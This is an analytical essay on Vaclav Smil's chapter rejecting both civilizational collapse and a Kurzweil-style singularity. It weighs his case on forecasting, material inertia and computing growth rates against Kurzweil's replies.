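# Vaclav Smil's chapter "Between Apocalypse and Singularity" and what it implies for AI

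## What does the chapter say, and which two futures does it reject?

Vaclav Smil is a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy and materials, and distinguished professor emeritus at the University of Manitoba. Penguin Random House, in *Vaclav Smil*, credits him with more than forty books. Much of that work is about how societies move from one source of energy to another, a process he describes as slow. According to *The realist*, a 2018 profile in the journal *Science*, he has forced climate advocates to reckon with the "vast inertia" behind the world's dependence on fossil fuels. In 2022 he published a book for general readers, *How the World Really Works*. Its seventh and last chapter is titled "Understanding the Future: Between Apocalypse and Singularity". In it Smil rejects two forecasts: that civilization will soon collapse, and that technology, led by artificial intelligence, will soon carry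 humanity past its present limits altogether.

The six chapters before it largely review things that people in rich countries use without noticing. In the first, on energy, Smil calculates that the world's supply of useful energy has grown about 3,500-fold since 1800, mostly thanks to coal, oil and gas. Food production depends on the same fuels to run tractors and transport and, above all, to make ammonia for nitrogen fertilizer. Reason's *Civilization Runs on Ammonia, Plastic, Steel, and Cement—for Now*, a review by a self-described techno-optimist, quotes his estimate that nearly 4 billion people would not be alive without synthetic ammonia. Smil calls ammonia, cement, steel and plastics the four pillars of modern civilization. Nobody can yet replace any of them, or make them without fossil fuels, in the quantities the world needs. Book Summaries' *How the World Really Works*, an unsigned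 digest, quotes a line from his materials chapter: "No AI, no apps, and no electronic messages will change that." In the next chapter, on globalization, he argues that world trade is a human construct that has gone into reverse before and could again.

The fifth chapter of *How the World Really Works* is about danger and how badly people judge it. Smil measures risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure. In a rich country the background risk of dying is about one in a million per hour. Driving in the United States carries a risk of about five in ten million, and terrorism there, averaged over 1995 to 2017, about six in a hundred billion. People fear terrorism far more than driving because they exaggerate unfamiliar dangers that others impose on them and play down familiar ones they choose. In *Book Review*, written for the London School of Economics, Daramus (2022) objects that the comparison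 misleads, because US deaths from terrorism rose by 37,500 percent in 2001, and road deaths could not rise that much in a single year. A long-run average is a poor guide to any danger whose worst case is far worse than its ordinary year. Smil does treat some rare global dangers separately, including pandemics and a solar storm strong enough to knock out power grids. His sixth chapter, on the environment, dismisses fears about running out of oxygen but takes water supply and climate change seriously.

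If billions of people depend on fuels and materials that nobody can replace quickly, how long can that last, and how fast could anything better take over? The publisher's summary, which Rowe (2025) reprints in *An excerpt from Vaclav Smil's How the World Really Works*, has a grander version of the question: "are we irrevocably doomed or is a brighter utopia ahead?" Near the beginning of *How the World Really Works*, Smil warns that readers will find neither laments about a world ending in 2030 nor "an infatuation with astonishingly transformative powers of artificial intelligence", and he defends that refusal in the last chapter.

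### The two words in the title

"Apocalypse" comes, through Latin, from the Greek word for "uncovering". It came to mean the end of the world because the Greek word is the title of the last book of the New Testament, a vision of the world's final days.

"Singularity" is a mathematical term for a point where a function stops having a finite value. For example, in y = 1/x, y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value when x is zero. Physicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and now a researcher at Google, traces its use for human history to the mathematician John von Neumann in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). In the 1950s von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity"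 beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the mechanism that most later versions share. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for a change so radical that people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend it. He says himself that he does not mean a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/(2045 − t) would when the year t reaches 2045. He forecasts exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals but is finite on every date.

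### What Kurzweil predicts

Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In 2005 he applied it to all of evolution, with technology continuing, ever faster, what biology began. In the 2024 book he states it more narrowly, saying that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Solid numbers support this narrower version. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out.

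The broad form leads to much stranger figures. Kurzweil held in *The Six Epochs* that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000. Ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the last decade, add up to 20,460 years. The result depends on whether "progress" as a whole doubles, which cannot be determined from the price of computing.

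He derives a timetable from this law. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, conversing by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his stronger claim that no human ability will remain beyond a machine by that year. He expects people to begin connecting the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, making AI an extension of the mind rather than a competitor. He places the singularity itself around 2045. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that it would extend minds "many millions-fold", whereas in the quotation in *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts a billionfold increase in effective intelligence.

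Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first five run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to the merger of human and machine intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganizes ordinary matter so that it computes as efficiently as physics allows. "Ultimately, the entire universe will become saturated with our intelligence", he wrote in 2005.

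Kurzweil also sees dangers in the singularity, though Smil more or less treats his view as pure cheerfulness. Kurzweil called the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" in 2005, and in the 2024 book he names engineered pandemics and runaway self-replicating machines among the ways it could go wrong. He writes that "our very survival is in question" if humanity fails to manage the transition, but he thinks the chances of managing it are good.

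### From two absolutes to an agnostic ending

Smil calls apocalypse and singularity "two absolutes" and writes that the real future will have to lie somewhere between them. That alone is close to a truism, since a range from the end of days to a thinking universe leaves very little out. The substance of the chapter is where he places the next few decades in that range, and why.

Catastrophists expect civilization to collapse soon. Techno-optimism is the belief that invention will quickly solve the main human problems, and the singularity is its extreme form. People used to speak of catastrophists and cornucopians (believers in endless plenty), but Smil finds those labels "too timid" because the two camps have since moved so far apart.

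The collapse Smil has in mind is mainly environmental and material. His catastrophists are people who could not imagine how humanity would meet its future needs for food, energy and materials. Elsewhere in the book he mocks climate prophets, such as a senior UN official who in 1989 gave governments ten years to solve the greenhouse effect. He introduces AI with the remark that one often reads how AI and deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) "will carry us all the way to the 'Singularity'", which puts it among the promises he thinks people have inflated. His contrast between collapse and Singularity leaves no obvious place for the possibility that AI might itself cause a catastrophe, which even Kurzweil allows.

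Smil next sorts forecasts into three kinds, trusting only the most modest, and reviews the failed predictions of catastrophists and techno-optimists. Catastrophists underestimated the ingenuity of farmers and engineers, who have kept up with a world population that has tripled since 1950. Smil thinks the techno-optimists, with their "endless near-miraculous solutions", have done about as badly.

His positive argument begins with inertia: very large systems of energy, food and materials can change only slowly. They need enormous flows of fuel and matter just to keep running. Efficiency improves, but only up to physical limits, and the substitutes have drawbacks of their own. Any new way of making an essential good must also supply nearly 8 billion people, and building that capacity takes decades. So he expects the four pillars to remain, tractors and combines to keep working the grain fields,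 and refined liquid fuels to power a major share of transport. He writes that "the fundamentals of our lives will not change drastically" for the next twenty to thirty years, and by fundamentals he means the physical base of life.

Smil uses COVID-19 as evidence against the optimists. He responds to how the rich countries handled it with "Homo deus indeed!", which mocks the title of Yuval Noah Harari's book about humans acquiring godlike powers. According to Book Summaries, Smil complains that all the celebrated digital and AI capabilities neither prevented nor controlled the pandemic, and that governments fell back on quarantine, a medieval tool. This is a fair criticism of the boasting of the time, but it is weak evidence about what later and more capable systems could do, because it concerns the technology of 2020.

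Smil also doubts that humanity is steadily getting better at avoiding disaster. Sometimes people saw a danger coming, stayed vigilant and found a fix that worked. At other times, he says, they were lucky, and he sees no clear sign that the ability to prevent failures has been growing across the board. Past escapes discredit the people who predicted apocalypse, but if some of those escapes were luck, they give optimists no guarantee about the next danger.

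Climate change is Smil's main case, and he takes it seriously even though he rejects apocalypse. He notes a growing conviction, "albeit not unanimous", that it is the risk most in need of urgent and effective action. He worries that little can happen until at least the top five emitting countries, responsible for 80 percent of emissions, agree to binding commitments. Those commitments will be expensive and must last at least two generations, and even drastic cuts would show no convincing benefit for decades. Smil cites a widely used model of climate and economy in which efforts launched in the early 2020s begin to yield a net economic benefit only around 2080, when someone who was thirty at the start would be close to ninety. The obstacle is more people's reluctance to pay for something they will not live to enjoy than the lack of an invention.

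Smil presents the resulting position as impartial. The familiar version of his statement is "I am not a pessimist or an optimist, I am a scientist." Daramus quotes a slightly longer version from the book's opening section, where it sets out the book's attitude before any of the evidence, and he disputes it. Following the philosopher Richard Rudner, he points out that scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they accept a hypothesis, and that this decision depends partly on values. Smil's scorn for nearly everything "green" looks to Daramus like a personal perspective that doesn't follow from the numbers alone. The criticism is reasonable, but it weakens Smil's claim to have no agenda more than it weakens his argument about inertia, which readers can check for themselves.

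Smil ends the chapter by calling himself agnostic about the distant future, meaning that he admits the limits of what anyone understands and expects advances, setbacks and failures to continue together. He rules out the singularity unconditionally, writing that there can be "no arrival at any singularity", but he rules out an "early end of days" only as long as people use what they have learned "with determination and perseverance".

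## Why does Smil distrust long-range forecasts, and does he escape his own objection?

Smil is agnostic about the distant future because he thinks very few forecasts deserve trust. In *How the World Really Works*, he sorts quantitative forecasts by how well anyone understands the process behind them.

The smallest group of forecasts covers well-understood processes with only a few possible outcomes. *Between Apocalypse and the Infinite*, an unsigned online summary of the chapter, gives the example of a United Nations population forecast for a country with a low birth rate. Apart from migrants, everyone who will be over twenty there in fifteen years is already alive, and birth and death rates usually change slowly, so the forecast is unlikely to be far wrong.

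A larger group of forecasts gets the direction of change right but leaves its size very uncertain. The summary's example is the spread of electric cars. Sales will probably keep rising, but estimates of how fast differ widely because the pace depends on battery prices, subsidies, charging points and drivers' preferences.

Smil calls many long-range forecasts "quantitative fables", meaning models full of numbers derived from layers of questionable assumptions. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of population, resources, industry and pollution, is the kind of model he means. Most of its runs ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. In *Limits to Growth Revisited* (2005), Smil recalled that when he first opened the book, he was surprised at the fuss over a work that "infuriatingly mixed so many truisms" into its case, such as the point that material consumption cannot grow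 exponentially forever.

Smil trusts only forecasts about well-understood processes, "especially when looking only a decade or so ahead". Part of the reason is that a forecast becomes less likely to be right with each uncertain assumption it needs. If a model of the world in 2050 needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35 percent of the time. Few assumptions about 2050 are even 90 percent likely to be right. Errors sometimes cancel out, but nobody can know beforehand that they will.

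Smil distrusts forecasts that attach a number to a distant year, such as 65 million electric cars sold annually by 2040 or net-zero carbon emissions in the European Union by 2037. He considers most of them "no better than simple guesses" and advises readers to avoid them or treat them as evidence of what people currently expect and want.

### Hunger, nuclear power and the trouble with trends

Smil backs this up with failed predictions from both camps. The catastrophists' great failure was their prediction about hunger. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. By Smil's figures, the malnourished share of the world's population instead fell from two in three in 1950 to one in eleven in 2019. Over the same period, the number of people the world could feed adequately rose from about 890 million to just over 7 billion.

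Techno-optimists of the 1950s expected nuclear power to become almost free. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Smil writes that nuclear generation peaked in 2006 and that its share of the world's electricity has since fallen to about 10 percent.

Smil's examples are famous blunders, which are not a fair sample because people forget the forecasts that came out roughly right. Better evidence for his distrust comes from a test of every serious forecast of one quantity, American energy use in 2000. Most expert forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 were too high. The experts did not foresee how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, and they were much too sure of their numbers.

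His general explanation is that inertia and discontinuities shape the future together. Inertia keeps the big systems on course for decades. Discontinuities are sudden events or breakthroughs that can't be predicted from trends, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union or a pandemic. In 1980, people already had microchips and container ships and knew about the greenhouse effect, but Smil argues that nobody then could have predicted China's economic surge or the offshoring that hollowed out the American rust belt.

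American oil is an example of the two working together. Production peaked in the 1970s and for decades seemed likely to keep declining. Then hydraulic fracturing, which cracks open rock to release the oil inside, raised output again. Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, cites this in *The Paradoxical Malthusian* (2020) as a striking case from Smil's earlier book *Growth* (2019). The breakthrough was a surprise, but the new oil went into the same kinds of refineries and engines as the old.

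Extremes are easy to picture because a forecaster can imagine collapse or a singularity by extending one trend until it outweighs everything else. Describing the mixed future that actually occurs would require knowing which trends will break, and when.

### The population that was due to become infinite

A forecast whose date recently arrived shows that a trend can fit the past very well and still mislead. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

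The usual model of unchecked growth is exponential: each person adds, on average, the same number of new people per year. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans were different because they communicate. More people can cooperate on more things, which improves living conditions, so the growth rate should itself rise with the size of the population. In its simplest form:

dN/dt = cN²

Here N is the population, t is the year and c is a constant. The solution is N = 1/(c(t₀ − t)), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. This is the kind of mathematical singularity that Kurzweil says he does not mean. Mathematicians call the pattern hyperbolic growth, and Smil includes it among the growth patterns he describes at the start of *Growth*.

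The team then fitted a slightly more flexible version to 24 estimates of world population, reaching back to the time of Christ:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent. The paper noted that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years using the population figures available in his day.

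| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy only began to decline around 1993. Its forecasts were therefore decent for more than thirty years, three times as long as the decade or so that Smil allows. But according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied growth of this kind, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, only eight years after the paper came out. A forecaster who checked only the population totals would have seen little reason to doubt the formula for another 25 years.

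This example doesn't fit Smil's explanation neatly, because the trend failed gradually, as billions of people decided to have fewer children, and not through a sudden break such as a pandemic or revolution. It also shows that a forecast's method matters more than its subject. The United Nations' population forecast for a low-fertility country is based on how actual people age and have children, whereas the doomsday formula, which also predicts population, assumes that whatever drove growth for two millennia will continue to do so.

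Von Foerster would not have been surprised to see the date pass. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and he chose the exact day, his birthday, as a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The complaint is true of the formula but less fair to the paper, which ended by calling for some way to bring the average family down to a little above two children. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster expected society to develop such a control. World fertility today is a little above two children per woman.

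Researchers still forecast population by fitting curves, the method that produced the doomsday date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the old hyperbolic pattern, finds that it has ended, and fits a new curve on which world population peaks in 2030 and then declines. The United Nations, which works from ages and birth rates, expects the peak in the 2080s. By Smil's rule, the United Nations forecast would be preferable, though the 2080s are well beyond the range in which even its method is reliable.

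### Does Smil's own forecast pass his test?

Smil predicts that the material fundamentals of life will not change drastically in the next 20 to 30 years, and that no singularity is coming. But in the same chapter he writes that the future as a whole "remains elusive even when looking just a generation ahead". A generation is 20 to 30 years, so his objection to long-range forecasts seems to apply to his own.

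Smil could reasonably answer that the two statements do not conflict, because a forecast that something will *not* happen is usually safer than a forecast of what will. Predicting that a particular horse will lose a race with twenty runners takes much less knowledge than naming the winner. He could add that his forecast about materials is among the trustworthy ones because it concerns a fairly well-understood process with a limited range of outcomes. Cement and steel plants last for decades, and replacing them takes decades more.

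This works for the material forecast. The forecast goes beyond his own limit of a decade or so, but steelworks last long enough to justify that. His claim is also modest, because much could change without drastically changing the fundamentals.

This defence works much less well for the singularity. Whether machines will come to far exceed human intelligence is not a well-understood process with few outcomes, and the lifetime of a cement kiln has little bearing on it. Smil also puts no date on his denial. His objection that discontinuities upset other people's forecasts applies to his own here, because if trends do not reveal breakthroughs in advance, they cannot rule them out either. His general distrust of forecasting supports the claim that Kurzweil has not shown a singularity will arrive around 2045, but it does not show that one will not arrive.

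In 1960 anyone could have rejected the doomsday formula's prediction of an infinite population in 2026 with complete confidence, without knowing anything about future birth rates, because an infinite number of people cannot fit on a finite planet. Confidently rejecting a forecast requires a reason of that sort, about what it predicts. Kurzweil forecasts nothing infinite, so Smil needs a different reason to reject his forecasts, and a list of other people's failed forecasts does not provide one.

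### How have Smil's forecasts turned out?

Smil looks ahead most fully in *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008), which covers the following fifty years and has the same tension as the later book. *Realistic Fortune Telling* (Calamai, 2009) reports that Smil rejects the idea of meaningful predictions about catastrophes and trends up to 2050. Yet The New York Review of Books describes him trying to calculate the odds of major disasters, including asteroid strikes and giant volcanic eruptions, before concluding that the only reliable forecast is "our inability to forecast".

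These two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the odds of an asteroid strike are based on how often strikes have happened and don't predict a date. Smil used the same approach for influenza and judged another pandemic within fifty years virtually certain. He was right, as one arrived in 2009, but past pandemics had been frequent enough to make this a fairly safe prediction. *Predicting the future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says few authors are as well qualified to write about the coming half-century and describes his predictions as cautious. Cautious predictions are more likely to be correct, but their success is weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill.

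Energy is a harder test, because there Smil has taken a side. Scientific American's *The great hope for a quick and sweeping transition to renewable energy* takes its title from his verdict that this hope is "wishful thinking". On the energy system as a whole, he has been right so far. During the first two decades of the century, the fossil share of the world's primary energy fell only from 87 to about 84 percent, while total fossil consumption rose by about 45 percent. In 2024, fossil fuels still supplied more than 80 percent of the world's energy. Over roughly the same two decades, Germany raised renewables from 11 to 40 percent of its electricity, but the fossil share of its primary energy fell only from about 84 to 78 percent.

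In electricity, by contrast, wind and solar grew from almost none of the world's supply in 2000 to about 15 percent in 2024. A London School of Economics review of *How the World Really Works* objects that mainstream forecasts have repeatedly underestimated clean energy, and that Smil gives electric cars too little credit. He offers the forecast of 65 million electric cars a year by 2040 as an example of empty prophecy, but it no longer looks silly. Sales passed 17 million in 2024, counting plug-in hybrids, and would reach 65 million by 2040 if they grew by less than 9 percent a year. The forecast may still fail, but Smil's scorn for forecasts that attach numbers to dates has not helped him see which ones were too low.

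Both results can be true because electricity makes up only about 18 percent of final energy consumption. A technology can take over a large share of the electricity supply within twenty years while steelworks, ships and fertilizer plants keep burning fossil fuels. Smil is most reliable on the energy system as a whole, but his argument is weakest where he assumes that every part of it changes just as slowly.

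Desrochers complains more broadly that Smil underrates human inventiveness, which he finds puzzling because Smil's own histories are full of it. Smil concedes that Malthus was wrong to expect food shortages to hold population down, and that economic growth turned out to be the best contraceptive. Yet he concludes in *Growth* that material growth must end. Desrochers thinks people in market economies keep finding new ways around scarcity by trading and by recombining what they already have. He admits that his own essay is one-sided too. A long run of past inventions cannot guarantee that the next one will arrive in time, which is Smil's point about luck.

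*Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, The New Atlantis' critical review of the same book, gives a similar example. Smil writes in the book that forecasting the state of civilization for generations to come "remains an impossible exercise", yet he argues that societies will have to impose limits on economic growth by the end of this century. The reviewer replies that population and economic growth will probably be close to stopping by then anyway, so the forecast could come true without showing that Smil was right about the reason.

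In 2018 Smil told *Science* that he had "never been wrong on these major energy and environmental issues", because he had nothing to sell. That probably does help. He was early and right about how slowly the world would give up fossil fuels, when many experts were too hopeful about both renewables and nuclear power. But a forecaster who mostly says that large things change slowly will be right in most decades and still miss the one when something large changes quickly.

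## Why does Smil think the singularity will not come?

Smil's main reason is how much material people use. According to *How the World Really Works*, people used about 150 million tons of ammonia and 370 million tons of plastics in 2019, but far more steel (1.8 billion tons) and cement (4.5 billion tons). Making these four materials takes about 17 percent of the world's primary energy, which is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or motion.

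Smil bases his argument about inertia on these quantities. No other substance is abundant enough to replace the four materials, so the only option is to make them in new ways. That means building a second set of plants about as large as the present one, which would take decades however fast electronics improves. "You can digitize the control process, but not the material force," he told the magazine Noema.

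Hydrogen is a good example. Steelmakers can use it instead of coke to turn ore into iron, and ammonia plants already need it as a raw material. Almost all of it now comes from fossil fuels. In *Innovation with grains of salt*, a 2024 essay for the Swiss bank Pictet, Smil puts annual output of "green" hydrogen, made from water with clean electricity, at 0.4 million tons. Using it to make the world's new steel and ammonia by 2050 would take nearly 150 million tons a year. Output would have to grow by about 26 percent a year for 26 years, and of the industries Smil discusses, only microchips have grown about that fast for so long.

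But heavy industry can expand quickly when it copies a known process, which is much easier than replacing one. In 2018 and 2019 China produced nearly as much cement as the United States did in the whole twentieth century, using a familiar kind of kiln. Demand for the old materials may also keep rising. Reason reports Smil's calculation that if, over the next three decades, poor countries repeated China's growth since 1990, steel output would have to rise 15-fold and cement output 10-fold.

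Still, a machine far more intelligent than any person could exist in a world that builds with concrete, so to reject the singularity itself, Smil also has to answer Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

### Computing as the exception

Smil thinks computing is an exception, and that its growth rate does not carry over to anything else people need. For decades the number of components on a microchip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. In *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), an essay adapted from his book *Invention and Innovation*, Smil puts this growth at about 35 percent a year since 1970. He finds nothing close to it in farming, energy or transport. He made a similar comparison earlier in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum). The right-hand column below shows some of his rates compounded over fifty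 years.

| What improved | Growth per year | Growth over 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asian rice harvests, 2000–2020 | 1% | 1.6 times |
| Efficiency of steam turbines, twentieth century | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| American corn yields since 1950 | 2% | 2.7 times |
| Energy stored per kilogram of battery, 1900–2022 | 2% | 2.7 times |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps, 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 3.6 times |
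| Microchip capacity since 1970 | 35% | about 3 million times |

American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a hostile review of *Invention and Innovation*, gives the same 35 percent annual growth for computing but a fifty-year gain of ten billion times. These figures are inconsistent, because a gain of ten billion times in fifty years needs a doubling every 18 months, or growth of about 59 percent a year. Smil writes that microchips in 2020 had more than 10 million times as many components as the first microprocessor, which Intel released in 1971. That is growth of about 39 percent a year.

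Smil's 35 percent is probably a continuous rate, in which growth compounds at every instant. In *Moore's Curse* he equates an 18-month doubling with 46 percent a year, which is correct only for continuous growth. A continuous rate of 35 percent means a doubling about every two years and a gain of more than 30 million times in fifty years. Either way, the gap between chips and crops is enormous.

The gap exists because engineers improved chips mainly by making their parts smaller. A symbol means the same thing however small it is, whereas an engine still has to move a car. City Journal's *Can't See for Miles* describes a car engine that had followed Moore's law as the size of an ant, with a thousand times the horsepower. Engineers can build engines that small, but those engines produce 100 billion times less power than a car's. A turbine also can't turn more than 100 percent of its heat into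 electricity, so its efficiency could never have improved a million times. These physical limits make some of Smil's comparisons a little unfair to the engineers, but they support his point that the rates differ for physical reasons.

Even a technology that improves quickly may be only a small part of what people pay for. Solar panels have become very cheap, but Smil writes in The Wall Street Journal that they make up only about 15 percent of the cost of an American home system. The rest goes on mounting, wiring, labour, permits and taxes. The cost of solar power fell by 55 percent between 2010 and 2015 but by just 20 percent in the next five years.

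Smil chose his examples himself, so independent evidence is useful. He cites a 2020 study by four economists, led by Bryan Kelly of Yale, who analysed the text of American patents from 1840 to 2010 to identify breakthroughs. In furniture, textiles, transport, metals and construction, breakthrough patents peaked before 1900. Only agriculture, medical equipment, and computers and electronics peaked after 1970. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that innovation as a whole keeps accelerating.

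Slow growth can still transform the world if it lasts long enough. By Smil's own figures in *How the World Really Works*, the human labour needed to grow a kilogram of American wheat fell from ten minutes to less than two seconds in two centuries. Labour productivity rose more than 300-fold, at slightly under 3 percent a year.

### Is computing slowing down too?

Smil also thinks that computing's exceptional period is ending. In The Wall Street Journal he notes that the best processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, but by less than 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. A leading chip had 1.9 billion transistors in 2008, and another had 23.6 billion ten years later, compared with the roughly 60 billion expected under Moore's law. He adds that a 2-nanometre connection would be only ten silicon atoms wide, so components must soon stop shrinking. However, names such as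 "2-nanometre" are now mostly marketing, and transistors are much larger than that.

Smil's figures do show a slowdown, but the transistor count still grew by about 29 percent a year during it. The speed of one processor also matters less for AI than it used to, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The amount of computing a dollar buys matters more, and Kurzweil's count of an 11,200-fold gain since his 2005 book implies growth of more than 60 percent a year. Smil and Kurzweil measure different things, and Kurzweil's measure is better for machine intelligence.

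### "A version of the world of 1974"

In the Pictet essay, Smil writes that hype about health and energy has been cautious compared with the claims people make for AI, above all Kurzweil's. He calls computing the most important exception to a general lack of acceleration. He concludes that the world of 2024 is "just a version of the world of 1974" because people still generate most electricity with large steam turbines, make new steel in blast furnaces and cement in rotary kilns, and cross oceans with gas turbines and diesel engines.

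That description fits the machines well, but it fits the people who benefit from them much less. Hundreds of millions of people live very differently because old technologies reached them. According to Smil's next book, *Speed*, China's economy quadrupled between 2000 and 2023, and the share of the world's people with a mobile phone rose from 1 percent in 1994 to 85 percent in 2023.

Smil attributes Kurzweil's words carelessly in the Pictet essay. He attributes a passage about "a rupture in the fabric of human history" to Kurzweil's 2005 book and one about immortal software-based humans to the 2024 book, but in *Speed* he quotes both from a single 2001 statement by Kurzweil. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, also gives 2001 as the date of that statement's claim about 20,000 years of progress. The mistake makes a prediction more than twenty years old look new. It does not badly misrepresent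 Kurzweil, since he still expects minds to merge with machines and spread through the universe.

Smil is less fair about ageing. Kurzweil predicts that between 2029 and 2035, people who look after their health and use new therapies will reach a point where growing older no longer raises their yearly chance of dying. Smil turns this into a promise of "eternal life". But someone with a constant 1 percent chance of dying each year would still die eventually, after another 100 years on average. Kurzweil's prediction is still very bold, and Smil has good reason to doubt it.

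In *Speed*, Smil also shows that extrapolating acceleration is an old habit. In a text from 1919, the American historian Henry Adams divided modern history into phases, each lasting about the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years led to an electric phase of 17.5 years and then an "ethereal" phase of just over four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the date moved to about 2025. Smil remarks that 2025 came without thought reaching any such limit. Adams's failed prediction is a good warning against dating a rupture from a pattern in history, but he had no measured quantity to extrapolate, whereas Kurzweil has decades of computing prices.

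Smil's book *Speed* has other evidence that modern life is not accelerating in every area. Penguin's *Speed*, the publisher's page for the book, lists how long several inventions took to spread: 19 years for mobile phones, 22 for radio, 24 for colour television and 17 for microwave ovens. According to Dialogue Review's *Faster, faster!*, Smil observes that jet engines have become about 2 percent more efficient each year since the 1960s, but airliners fly no faster, because costs rise steeply near the speed of sound. The reviewer adds that information technology, and AI in particular, may be an outlier. Kirkus Reviews' *Speed* complains that Smil often piles up figures and draws only rudimentary conclusions from them. His case against the singularity has the same flaw, because his figures show that most things improve slowly, but Kurzweil's forecast depends mainly on information technology,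 which does not.

### Kurzweil's replies

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the argument from mass by saying that computing can keep growing exponentially for a long time, because each operation needs very little matter and energy, and needs less as components shrink. Physics leaves plenty of room for this, since present chips use far more than the minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules needed to erase one bit of information at room temperature. Total energy use can still rise if the number of operations grows faster than the energy per operation falls, as AI's growing demand for electricity shows. But a shortage of power stations would only delay machine intelligence.

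Kurzweil also counts improvements in software. In remarks on a web page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the overall gain is the hardware gain multiplied by the software gain. If a dollar buys a thousand times as much computing, and a better program needs only a thousandth as many operations, the same dollar does a million times as much work. Smil's transistor counts don't include the software gain.

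Kurzweil answers the objection that computing's growth does not carry over to the physical world by arguing that AI will carry it over. In a June 2024 essay for The Economist, quoted in Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on How AI Will Transform Energy, Manufacturing, and Medicine*, he says that AI can sift through billions of chemistries in simulation. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says that scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2022, and that AlphaFold 2, an AI model from Google DeepMind, then produced more than 200 million.

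This is Kurzweil's best reply, because all of Smil's growth rates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. They cannot show how fast a field will improve once machines do much of that work. But finding a better battery material is only the start, and somebody still has to dig the mines and build the factories. Knowing a protein's shape is also an early step towards a drug that doctors can prescribe. Econlib's writer thinks Kurzweil is probably wrong about medicine. Bownds (2024) reprints the Economist essay in *How AI will transform physical world* as "a fun read", but has too many reservations about its details to list.

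Kurzweil also points to his record. Stanford held a conference about his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He told Science Friday that about a thousand people came and that everybody agreed it would happen, but not within thirty years. On the web page he recalls several hundred experts, about 80 percent of whom agreed it would happen but expected it to take a century. In either version, his date looks far better in 2026 than theirs.

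Kurzweil's other predictions have been much less accurate than he claims. In 2010 he judged 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to independently grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated a little over 40 percent of those for 2009 as true or weakly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false. So Kurzweil's good judgment about machine intelligence is little reason to trust his dates for everything else.

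Smil's judgment of AI also has problems. In *Invention and Innovation*, Smil (2023) mocks the idea that computers would replace radiologists by pointing out that IBM announced the sale of its medical AI business, Watson, in January 2022, but one company's failed product is weak evidence about what AI can do. He also writes that there were no fully self-driving cars in 2022, although driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in a limited area around Phoenix.

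### Is slow progress a choice?

The American Affairs reviewer accepts that progress outside computing has been slow but denies that physics is the reason. He contrasts Smil's physical explanation with a social one that he associates with the investor Peter Thiel, in which bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology have held invention back. On this view, societies could speed up invention again if they wanted to.

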